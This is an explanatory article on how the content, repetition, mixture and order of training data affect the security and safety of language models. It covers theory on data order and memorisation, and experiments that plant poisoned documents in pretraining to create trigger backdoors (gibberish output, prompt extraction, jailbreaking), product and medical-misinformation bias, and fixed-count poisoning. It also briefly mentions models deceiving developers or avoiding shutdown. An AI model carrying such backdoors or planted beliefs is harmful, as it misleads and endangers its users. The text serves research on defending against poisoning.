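# How the composition and order of training data affect the security and safety of AI models

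## What training data is and how a model learns from it

Training data is what a machine-learning model learns its abilities and habits from. For a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding assistants, the data is mostly text, and there is far too much for anyone to read. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that recent open-weight models, whose developers publish the finished parameters, train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Most of this text comes from the open web. The whole collection is called the training corpus, and a corpus is uncurated when no one has checked most of it. Developers run automatic filters on nearly every large corpus, but a filter that counts symbols or scores prose style does not establish whether a page is true, private or planted.

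The composition and order of training data affect two kinds of problems. Outsiders may tamper with the data or extract private text from the finished model. A model may also learn from its data to behave in ways its developers did not want, even without outside interference.

### Tokens, loss and gradient descent

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each a number. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words break into several. Tokenizers differ in vocabulary, so token counts from different projects are only roughly comparable.

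A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation depends on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers that usually run into the billions. Training compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and assigns a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This quantity is the negative log-likelihood of token xₜ given the tokens before it. The loss is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The average loss over a text measures how well a model predicts it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) uses loss as the main measure of a model's progress because scores on common question-answering benchmarks are less smooth.

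Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss, and the training program moves every parameter a little the other way. It does this for one batch of examples at a time:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ × (average gradient over batch k, computed at θₖ)

Here θₖ is the parameters after k updates, and ηₖ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Developers mostly use refinements of this rule that also keep running averages of past gradients. Image models learn the same way from pictures, often with captions or labels, but use a different loss.

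Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report training figures for a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with its data and code. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens in batches of about 4 million tokens, so each update averaged over some 500 sequences, and pretraining took well over a million updates. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 2,000 updates and then fell to a tenth of that peak. The model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in total, or roughly 850 per parameter, which is far above the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of about 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues identified in 2022 as the best use of a fixed amount of computation. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. Their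 developers accept the extra training cost because the finished model is cheaper to run.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model starts from random parameters and learns to predict each next token in a large corpus. The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality data. The term is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, from hearsay, to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes more specialised data with some general text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the number used in its pretraining. Selected pages from the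 general web crawl supplied 22.5 per cent of these tokens. Much of the rest was synthetic text, which other models had written or rewritten, and it included worked mathematics, answers to questions and instructions of the kind more usual in post-training. Training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, then prepared it for long documents.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that acts through software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. *There is no posttraining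 data commons* (Hall, 2026) describes pretraining as consuming documents and post-training as consuming tasks. A reinforcement learning task needs a world (such as a code repository frozen at one moment), an intent, tools and a grader. The model learns largely from its own output in reinforcement learning, and developers shape that text only indirectly, through their choice of tasks and graders.

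Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, as when a company trains a released model further on its own records.

### How a web corpus comes about

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has offered a free archive of the web since 2007. By its own count, the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion every month. The pages gathered before 2023 contain 240 trillion tokens of text, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Large companies seem to have switched to their own crawlers, as Hall notes, but open models still get the vast majority of their pretraining data from public collections like Common Crawl.

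Ettinger and colleagues describe how they turned 252.6 billion crawled web documents into a training corpus. They first used simple rules to remove pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or spam phrases, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. They then deduplicated the corpus, which means removing exact or near copies of documents or passages. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within the documents, which removed 14 per cent of the remaining text. Classifiers then sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. The quality classifier was trained to distinguish sets of instructions, forum explanations and chats from ordinary web text, so a high grade means that a document resembles those sets, not that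 it is accurate.

The developers still had to choose the data mixture, the shares of different sources or kinds of content. They trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters on different blends, fitted a regression from blend to test performance, and solved for the blend with the best predicted performance, under a limit on how often any kind of data could recur. The outcome differs a good deal from the pool they started with:

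| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix | Mix relative to pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
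| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The ratios in the last column are averages, and individual documents varied widely. About two thirds of the web documents in the pool were not used in training, while those with the highest grades could appear up to seven times.

Shuffling is the last step in preparing the data. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) describes a common method in which the program joins documents end to end in random order, with a marker token between them, and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. A document can therefore be split across two sequences, and it shares a batch with unrelated text.

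Marin, another open project, works on a larger scale. According to Held, its September 2026 corpus started from 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 2.13 trillion of those tokens. Most of the volume comes from a few organisations whose datasets derive from the same public crawls. A page in one of those crawls can therefore end up in the training data of many developers who never looked at it.

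### Content, repetition, mixture and order

Content is what the documents contain, and repetition is how many times the model is trained on the same or nearly the same text. Some repetition is deliberate, as with Olmo 3's best-graded pages, and some is an accidental result of how websites work. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) records a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl and that only a search for identical strings detected. Repetition also comes from overlap between datasets. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model with a fully auditable training run, whose training data combined two filtered web collections without removing the near-duplicates between them.

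Mixture refers to the proportions of different data in a training corpus. It is easy to confuse with repetition, which is how many times the same data appears. If a corpus contains a thousand copies of a page, adding other data reduces their share of the corpus but not their number. Dilution uses this effect to make planted or sensitive data a smaller share of training. Only experiments can show whether a model responds to the number of copies or to their share.

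Data order is the sequence in which examples reach the model, and a curriculum is an order that someone chose on purpose. The succession of pretraining, midtraining and post-training is itself a curriculum. Order enters the mathematics differently from the other properties. Over a whole corpus the total loss is a weighted sum,

L(θ) = n₁ℓ₁(θ) + n₂ℓ₂(θ) + …

where ℓᵢ is the loss on document i and nᵢ the number of its copies. Content decides which terms occur, and repetition and mixture set their weights. Order is absent from the sum. It matters only because training takes one step after another: each gradient depends on parameters that earlier batches have already moved, and the learning rate changes along the way.

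In practice, changing one of these properties often changes another. A developer who wants more mathematical text than the web supplies has to repeat some of it, and saving the mathematics for the end of training changes the mixture of data at every stage.

### Poisoning, backdoors and memorisation

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. For example, someone might edit a few hundred web pages so that chatbots later trained on them recommend a fraudulent software package. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound programs unless the user mentions a certain company, and then leave a security hole. The trigger here is the company's name, but it could also be a nonsense string that no ordinary user would type. The attack success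 rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. It means little unless compared with how often the same behaviour appears without the trigger.

Memorisation means that a model retains specific training examples. For example, a model given the opening words of an e-mail signature may complete it with a real person's telephone number. Extraction means getting a model to output memorised text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to measure memorisation. A strict test supplies the first tokens of a training passage and checks whether the model reproduces the rest word for word, while a looser one accepts close paraphrase. Other tests check whether the model's loss on the passage is unusually low, or whether it correctly recalls details such as a date of birth.

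All of these can count a good guess as memorisation. For example, a model may complete a list of the months without having memorised any particular page. Counterfactual memorisation avoids this error by comparing a model that trained on the example with one that did not. Retraining once per example would take too much computation, so researchers train fewer models and leave a subset of the data out of each.

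### Security and safety

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two fields by intent. Security is resistance to deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and safety is the avoidance of unintended harm. By these definitions, tampering with training data or extracting it is a security problem, while bad behavior by a model that no one attacked is a safety problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), draws a similar boundary. It covers poisoning and data extraction but excludes flaws that arise without an adversary. Usage varies, however, and Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report puts malicious use under safety.

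A common safety measure is the misalignment rate, the share of test scenarios in which a model picks an action its developers would not want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

The distinction between security and safety does not affect gradient descent, because a document produces the same gradient whether its author wrote it in malice, in error or as fiction. For example, if a website's template contains an administrator's password, the password is repeated on every page of the site, and a model that memorises it may reveal it to an attacker. If the template contains a wrong drug dose instead, the model may pass it on to a patient without an attacker being involved. The two categories also overlap, because a successful poisoning attack can produce the same bad behaviour that safety researchers worry about.

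### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theoretical work proves results about a simplified description of learning. If the proof is correct, the causal claim holds wherever the assumptions are met, and it can apply to models of any size. The proof does not establish whether a training run over trillions of tokens meets those assumptions.

Training runs that differ in only one respect give the most direct evidence of cause and effect in real models. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same corpus, but inserted extra passages into the data for one model in each pair. They randomly assigned each passage to appear between zero and 256 times, so the number of copies did not depend on its wording. Experiments this controlled are limited in model size and amount of training data. Their largest models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, compared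 with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million. A controlled comparison needs at least two runs, and more if the researchers want to measure how much runs differ by chance.

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so experimenters can use larger models and compare many datasets. If two copies of a model are fine-tuned on datasets that differ in one respect, comparing them supports a causal claim about the effect of that difference on that starting model. The comparison cannot show what the same documents would have done in pretraining, where they would have come earlier in training and been mixed with trillions of other tokens.

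Observational studies examine models that others have already trained, including the largest ones. The researchers did not choose the training data and often do not know what it contains. A model may reproduce a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it appeared repeatedly in training, and researchers can seldom tell which from observation alone, as Wei and colleagues note. The exceptions are cases where chance determined which texts were included.

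A well-documented case of tampering with a real dataset or product proves that an attack is possible outside the laboratory, at the scale at which it took place. Such cases seldom isolate the effect of the data from that of the rest of the system. They also can't show how often attacks occur or succeed, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or went unnoticed.

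## What theory predicts about rare examples, repetition and order

The update rule for gradient descent alone shows that the order of the data matters. Suppose two training examples have losses L₁ and L₂. At the starting parameters θ₀, these losses have gradients g₁ and g₂ and second derivatives H₁ and H₂, which measure how fast each gradient changes as the parameters change. With many parameters, each second derivative is a matrix called the Hessian, but the formulas below keep the same form.

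### Two training steps in two orders

A step on example 1 moves the parameters to θ₀ − ηg₁, where η is the learning rate. At this new point the gradient of L₂ is no longer g₂ but roughly g₂ − ηH₂g₁. A second step, on example 2, therefore ends at

θ₁₂ ≈ θ₀ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁

The reverse order ends at

θ₂₁ ≈ θ₀ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₁g₂

The first three terms agree, so the gap between the end points is

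θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ ≈ η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

For smooth losses the error in this approximation is of order η³, as Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves.

Suppose there is one parameter, θ, with losses L₁ = ½(θ − 1)² and L₂ = 2(θ + 1)², which are lowest at 1 and −1. Training starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.1, where the gradients are −1 and 4 and the second derivatives are 1 and 4. A step on example 1 moves θ to 0.1, where the gradient of L₂ is 4.4, and a step on example 2 then moves it to −0.34. In the other order, the first step moves θ to −0.4, where the gradient of L₁ is −1.4, and the second moves it to −0.26. The first result minus the second is −0.08, and the formula gives the same value, 0.01 × (−4 − 4) = −0.08. The match is exact because the losses are quadratic. Training on an example last leaves θ closer to that example's minimum than training on it first. Halving the learning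 rate would cut the gap to a quarter.

Sweeney also used the formula to predict which order of two datasets would give the lower loss on a third. For instruction-tuning data, the prediction was right in 98.1 per cent of cases after one step on each dataset and in 73.1 per cent after 20 steps on each. In a separate set of 1,020 trials on a Llama model, accuracy fell to 65.3 per cent at 50 steps per dataset, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The formula describes a real mechanism, but it loses much of its predictive power within a hundred steps, and a pretraining run may take more than a million.

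### What shuffling averages out

A longer run adds one correction for every pair of batches. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the order-dependent part of a full pass over the data as η² times the sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. Random shuffling gives every pair an equal chance of either order, so on average it favours neither. In the example above, the two end points average −0.30, the same point the program would reach if it computed both gradients at the starting point. Anyone who controls the order can stop its effects from averaging out, which is how data-order attacks work.

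Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that with a small learning rate, the average training path under random shuffling stays close to a smooth descent on a modified loss. This loss includes a penalty on large batch gradients that does not depend on any particular order. An actual run, however, follows one order. If the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley, the order affects the path training takes but not where it ends. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and *The Order Is The Message* (2026) points out that the order can then affect which one training settles in.

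The derivation also assumes that each step uses only the current gradient, whereas common optimisers such as AdamW also use running averages. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that these averages make the gap between two orders proportional to η instead of η², and therefore larger, since η is small. Running averages spread each gradient's effect on the parameters over many steps. By the end of a 16-step window with typical settings, the first gradient has had about 82 per cent of its effect and the last only 10 per cent. The gradients have the rest of their effect if training continues, so the imbalance matters most at the end of short runs.

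Sweeney measured the effect of data order by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 different shuffles for each. At the highest learning rate, the mean difference in loss between the mixtures was 0.0013, while shuffling alone produced a standard deviation of 0.0042. A comparison based on one shuffle per mixture had the opposite sign to the average in 43.7 per cent of cases. The differences are tiny in absolute terms, but a small effect found in a fine-tuning experiment with one run per dataset may be due to the shuffle rather than the data.

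### How later training erodes an example

The effect of a single example also fades as training goes on. Take a quadratic loss with second derivative h and its minimum at a. Each update then multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor:

θₖ₊₁ − a = (1 − ηh)(θₖ − a)

If one unusual example displaces the parameter, each later step on an ordinary example multiplies that displacement by 1 − ηh. At ηh = 0.01, about 37 per cent of it is left after 100 steps and 0.7 per cent after 500. The rate depends on the curvature h, which differs greatly between directions in a model's parameter space. In a direction where h is a hundred times smaller, the displacement takes 10,000 steps to fall to 37 per cent, and where h is zero it never fades.

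The same calculation shows how repetition strengthens the effect of an unusual example. If a copy appears every m steps, its effect adds to what remains from earlier copies, and the total approaches 1/(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵐ) times the effect of a single copy. At ηh = 0.01, copies 500 steps apart have barely more effect than a single copy, while copies 100 steps apart have 1.6 times the effect and copies 10 steps apart have 10.5 times.

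A falling learning rate weakens the recency effect in two ways. Late examples move the parameters less, and the smaller late steps erase less of the effect of earlier examples. The table gives the effect that remains at the end of training for an example with a fixed gradient on the quadratic loss. An effect of 1 is the parameter change that the example would cause at the peak learning rate, where ηh = 0.01. In the last column, the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 10,000 steps.

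| Steps left after the example | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.061 |
| 3,000 | practically 0 | 0.003 |

With the falling learning rate, examples seen about 1,000 steps before the end have the most influence, and the very last examples have almost none. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for AdamW by treating the model's parameters as a moving average of past updates. Decaying the rate to zero makes that average cover more updates late in training, which reduces noise from individual batches.

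Measurements on language models also show that the data seen last is not always the most influential. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on its training data, in the order the model saw it. When the learning rate fell in abrupt steps, the loss was sometimes lowest on data from well before the end. Models retrained with the high-quality data in that segment did best. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, more curated data in the last tenth of training improved benchmark scores when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered them when the rate had been falling smoothly all along. The developers conjecture that the rate was by then too low for the model to adapt.

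### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples count?

Whether adding clean data protects a model against a fixed amount of poisoned data depends on how much the clean examples affect the parameters that respond to the trigger. It should protect the model if later training weakens the effect of every earlier example. A toy model can illustrate this, though it does not describe any real system.

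Let a single weight w connect the trigger to the planted behaviour. It starts at 0, and the behaviour appears once w exceeds 1. Each poisoned example adds 0.01 to w, and each clean example multiplies w by 1 − ε. If n poisoned examples are spread evenly among N clean ones, the final weight is approximately

w ≈ 0.01 × n × (1 − e^(−εN)) / (εN)

When clean examples never touch the trigger's weight, ε is zero and the formula reduces to 0.01n, so only the number of poisoned examples counts. When ε is positive and N is large enough, w approaches 0.01 × (n/N)/ε, which depends on the share. With 250 poisoned examples the results are:

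| Clean examples | Poisoned share | w with no erosion | w with ε = one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 2.5 | 2.49 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 2.5 | 0.25 |

With slight erosion, the backdoor survives a hundredfold increase in clean data but disappears after a further tenfold increase. Researchers who stopped at a million clean examples would find a backdoor at every size they tested and might conclude that only the number of poisoned examples matters. Order also affects w, which in the bottom row with erosion would be 2.5 if all the poison came last and about 0.0001 if it all came first.

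For a nonsense string that never occurs in ordinary text, ε is close to zero because training on clean documents does not directly change the model's response to the string. It is unlikely to be exactly zero, because language models use the same parameters for many inputs and a common setting called weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at every update. The constant push of 0.01 is also a simplification, since the gradient shrinks once the model predicts the poisoned examples well. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) offers some support for the contrast between poisoned and clean examples. It approximates the combined gradient of poisoned images as their number times a common trigger gradient, while the gradients of varied clean images partly cancel.

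Experimental results so far are closer to the column without erosion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attack's success in pretraining depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same for 161 fine-tuning runs, but adds that clean examples kept the planted behaviour tied to its trigger, an effect the toy model leaves out.

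Formal theory has been slower to arrive at small numbers. According to Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, earlier proofs needed either a large amount of poison or an attacker who knew the clean data exactly. They prove that one poisoned example can be enough for linear models and for simple neural networks, even if the attacker knows only general facts such as the size of the dataset and the range of its inputs. For a linear classifier, the example must have a magnitude r greater than

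½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where n is the number of training examples, R is the largest magnitude of a clean input, C is a setting of the training procedure, and τ bounds how closely any clean input aligns with the poisoned one. The required magnitude grows with the dataset if the two overlap. If τ were zero, n would drop out and the bound would be 1/√C, just as clean data drops out of the toy model when ε is zero. The proof does not carry over directly to text, because an attacker can scale up the numbers in an input vector but cannot make a word a thousand times larger.

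Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse how the poisoned share of the training data affects a backdoor attack. They solve exactly for a small classifier trained on two overlapping clouds of points, where the attacker shifts some points in a trigger direction and relabels them. If the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, the attacker needs a trigger ten times stronger when the classifier cannot adapt its internal features, but only about three times stronger when it can. Seddik and Seddik present this as consistent with the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model is nearly constant. The result explains that finding only in part, since a fixed number of poisoned examples would still need a stronger trigger as the corpus grew. Their method makes this dependence on share almost inevitable, because it minimises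 an average over an unlimited supply of data, in which only proportions appear.

In the classifiers analysed in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), the most effective trigger lies in the direction where clean data varies least, so clean examples do little to correct the model's response to it. Attack success in these classifiers rises with trigger strength up to a point and then declines.

### Why accuracy may require memorising rare examples

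Like triggers, private details and obscure facts are rare, and a model that ignored rare examples would be safer in some respects. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that such a model would also be less accurate. The argument concerns classification, where each example has one label. Each class consists of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide into species seen from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. The learner does not know their frequencies in advance, and it often cannot label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen an example from it.

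In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of around 1/n and are likely to appear again in use, so memorising their labels helps. Others are outliers that may never recur. A learner cannot tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so it must memorise both to benefit from the first. The same holds for many mislabelled examples, provided the given label is still the most likely one. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, memorising it is unnecessary and can do harm.

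Feldman turns this into a lower bound on error:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once among the n examples (it is unrelated to the τ of Peinemann and colleagues). If α is a subpopulation's frequency, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, ignoring these examples raises the error by about 7 percentage points, and even the best possible learner has an error of about 15 per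 cent.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 models on random 70 per cent subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on subsets of the smaller CIFAR-100. They used these models to estimate each training image's counterfactual memorisation, which is how much training on the image raises a model's chance of labelling it correctly. For about 32 per cent of ImageNet images, the increase was at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for an equal number of random images.

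That margin is modest, but Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more closely in a second experiment. They looked for memorised training images that each strongly affected accuracy on a particular test image, and found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100. Retraining without the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. On the paired test images alone, accuracy fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Most of the affected test images depended on one training image, as the theory predicts. Part of the benefit of memorisation came from flaws in the datasets, because the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs had weaker links, and these mostly showed similar objects in unrelated pictures.

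### From image labels to one pass over text

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, and found that the most memorised examples tended to be atypical. A language model, by contrast, predicts every token of a document, and many tokens follow from grammar or context. It can learn a rare fact from a page without being able to reproduce the page verbatim. Feldman mentions later work proving that some data distributions require a learner to memorise whole examples, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

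In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained 18 open models on strings from artificial languages with known grammars, so that they could separate knowledge of the grammar from memory of a string. The models began to memorise some strings before they had reached their best performance on the language. They memorised frequent strings first when memorisation was measured by a fixed loss threshold, but rare strings first when it was measured against a model that had not trained on the string, because a model can often predict a frequent string from others like it. However, these models trained on the same data many times, whereas large language models train on most documents only once or a few times.

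Feldman's bound measures how much error a learner adds, relative to the best possible algorithm, by not fitting an example. It does not show that gradient descent will fit an example after the single update it gets in one pass, and the erosion calculation suggests that much of that update may fade. A model that trains on hundreds of tokens per parameter also cannot store them all. The general form of Feldman's theorem has a separate error penalty for failing to fit examples that appear twice, three times and so on. This penalty rises with the number of appearances, because frequent items are more likely to come up again. Repetition also gives gradient descent more chances to renew an example's effect before it fades. Both arguments therefore predict that models trained in about one pass will retain repeated passages more reliably than passages that appear once.

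## Experiments that plant harmful documents in pretraining data

Theory does not settle whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. The direct test is to train a model from scratch on a corpus with planted documents and compare it with one trained without them. Because pretraining is so expensive, researchers long planted backdoors by fine-tuning existing models instead. But developers can check much of their fine-tuning data by hand, which they cannot do with a web corpus. If an attacker can poison only the pretraining data, the planted behaviour also has to survive post-training on clean data.

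### Four attacks with 0.1 per cent of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to carry this test through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, about 5 per cent of the corpus behind the original OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. Poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens and were placed at random positions. These documents imitated chats in the formats of five existing models. None used the format that the new models would later learn, because an outside attacker would not know it. Every model then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

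Each model was poisoned with one of four attacks, three of which were backdoors. In the denial-of-service attack, the trigger makes the model produce gibberish. In context extraction, it makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain a company's private instructions. In jailbreaking, it makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The fourth attack, belief manipulation, has no trigger and is meant to make the model favor one product over another, or state a false fact, to any user.

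The denial-of-service attack worked best. After post-training, poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100 per cent of the prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they produced gibberish no more often than clean models did. Zhang and colleagues counted an output as gibberish if a separate model gave it a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) above 100, which means that this model gave each token a probability of less than about 1 per cent on average.

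In the context extraction test, which used a hand-written attack, the larger poisoned models leaked more of their prompts than clean models, while the smallest leaked slightly less. To test belief manipulation, Zhang and colleagues planted 40 phrasings of each of 100 comparisons and kept 10 other phrasings of each for testing. On these held-back questions, poisoned models were biased towards the planted answer for both products and facts. For example, one of the 7-billion-parameter models generated the answer that California is larger than Texas.

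The jailbreaking attack did not measurably persist. Poisoned models given the trigger were not consistently less safe than clean ones, although the trigger changed their behaviour and often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to respond to the trigger with a coherent harmful answer. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 63 per cent for the OLMo model of the same size, which was trained on the whole corpus. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about more capable models.

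Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison only for the denial-of-service attack. It worked about as well at 0.01 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, and at 0.001 per cent, or one million tokens, it still clearly persisted through post-training. Every corpus had 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the corpus fell together, and the experiment could not separate their effects. The results were nevertheless widely quoted as percentages.

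### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied poisoning that causes harm without a trigger. They replaced part of the Pile, a public text collection, with machine-written articles containing false medical advice. The team trained seven models of 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was trained on clean data, and false articles made up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the tokens for the other six. They also trained models of 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. The team then had the models complete short phrases about medical conditions and treatments, and reviewed hundreds of the completions for harmful content.

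A separate experiment on vaccines used far less poison. The researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, report that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001 per cent) with 2,000 false articles increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a reposted news report, over 7 per cent of answers were harmful at this dose and over 10 per cent at ten times the dose. The clean models must therefore have produced some harmful answers too, so the poison accounts for only part of these totals. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so these tests would not have revealed the problem.

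As in the belief-manipulation experiment, the false statements affected answers to new questions without a trigger. But these were text-completion models, not assistants that had gone through post-training, which might correct some of the errors or leave them in place.

Kowatek also quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as many tokens, so the estimate assumes that the poisoned share of the corpus has to stay the same as the corpus grows. If so, larger corpora give some protection.

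### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of data, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the Chinchilla-optimal amount. They tested each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data. They ran each setting three times, which produced 72 models.

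The planted behaviour was again denial of service, which researchers can measure during pretraining without turning the model into an assistant. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 per cent for the one with 13 billion.

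The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in each run, once the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. This pattern was clearest with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges of all the runs overlapped throughout training.

Comparisons across model sizes vary both the model's size and the amount of clean text. Larger models may learn more from each document, which may offset the dilution by additional clean text. The runs on half and double the usual data avoid this problem by varying the clean data while keeping model size fixed. The attack worked about equally well across this range, which is the strongest evidence from full pretraining that the number of harmful documents matters rather than their share. But the range is only a factor of four, and the toy model in the previous section shows how a slow decline can go unnoticed over a limited range. The models in these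 runs also trained on only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, far fewer than many production models.

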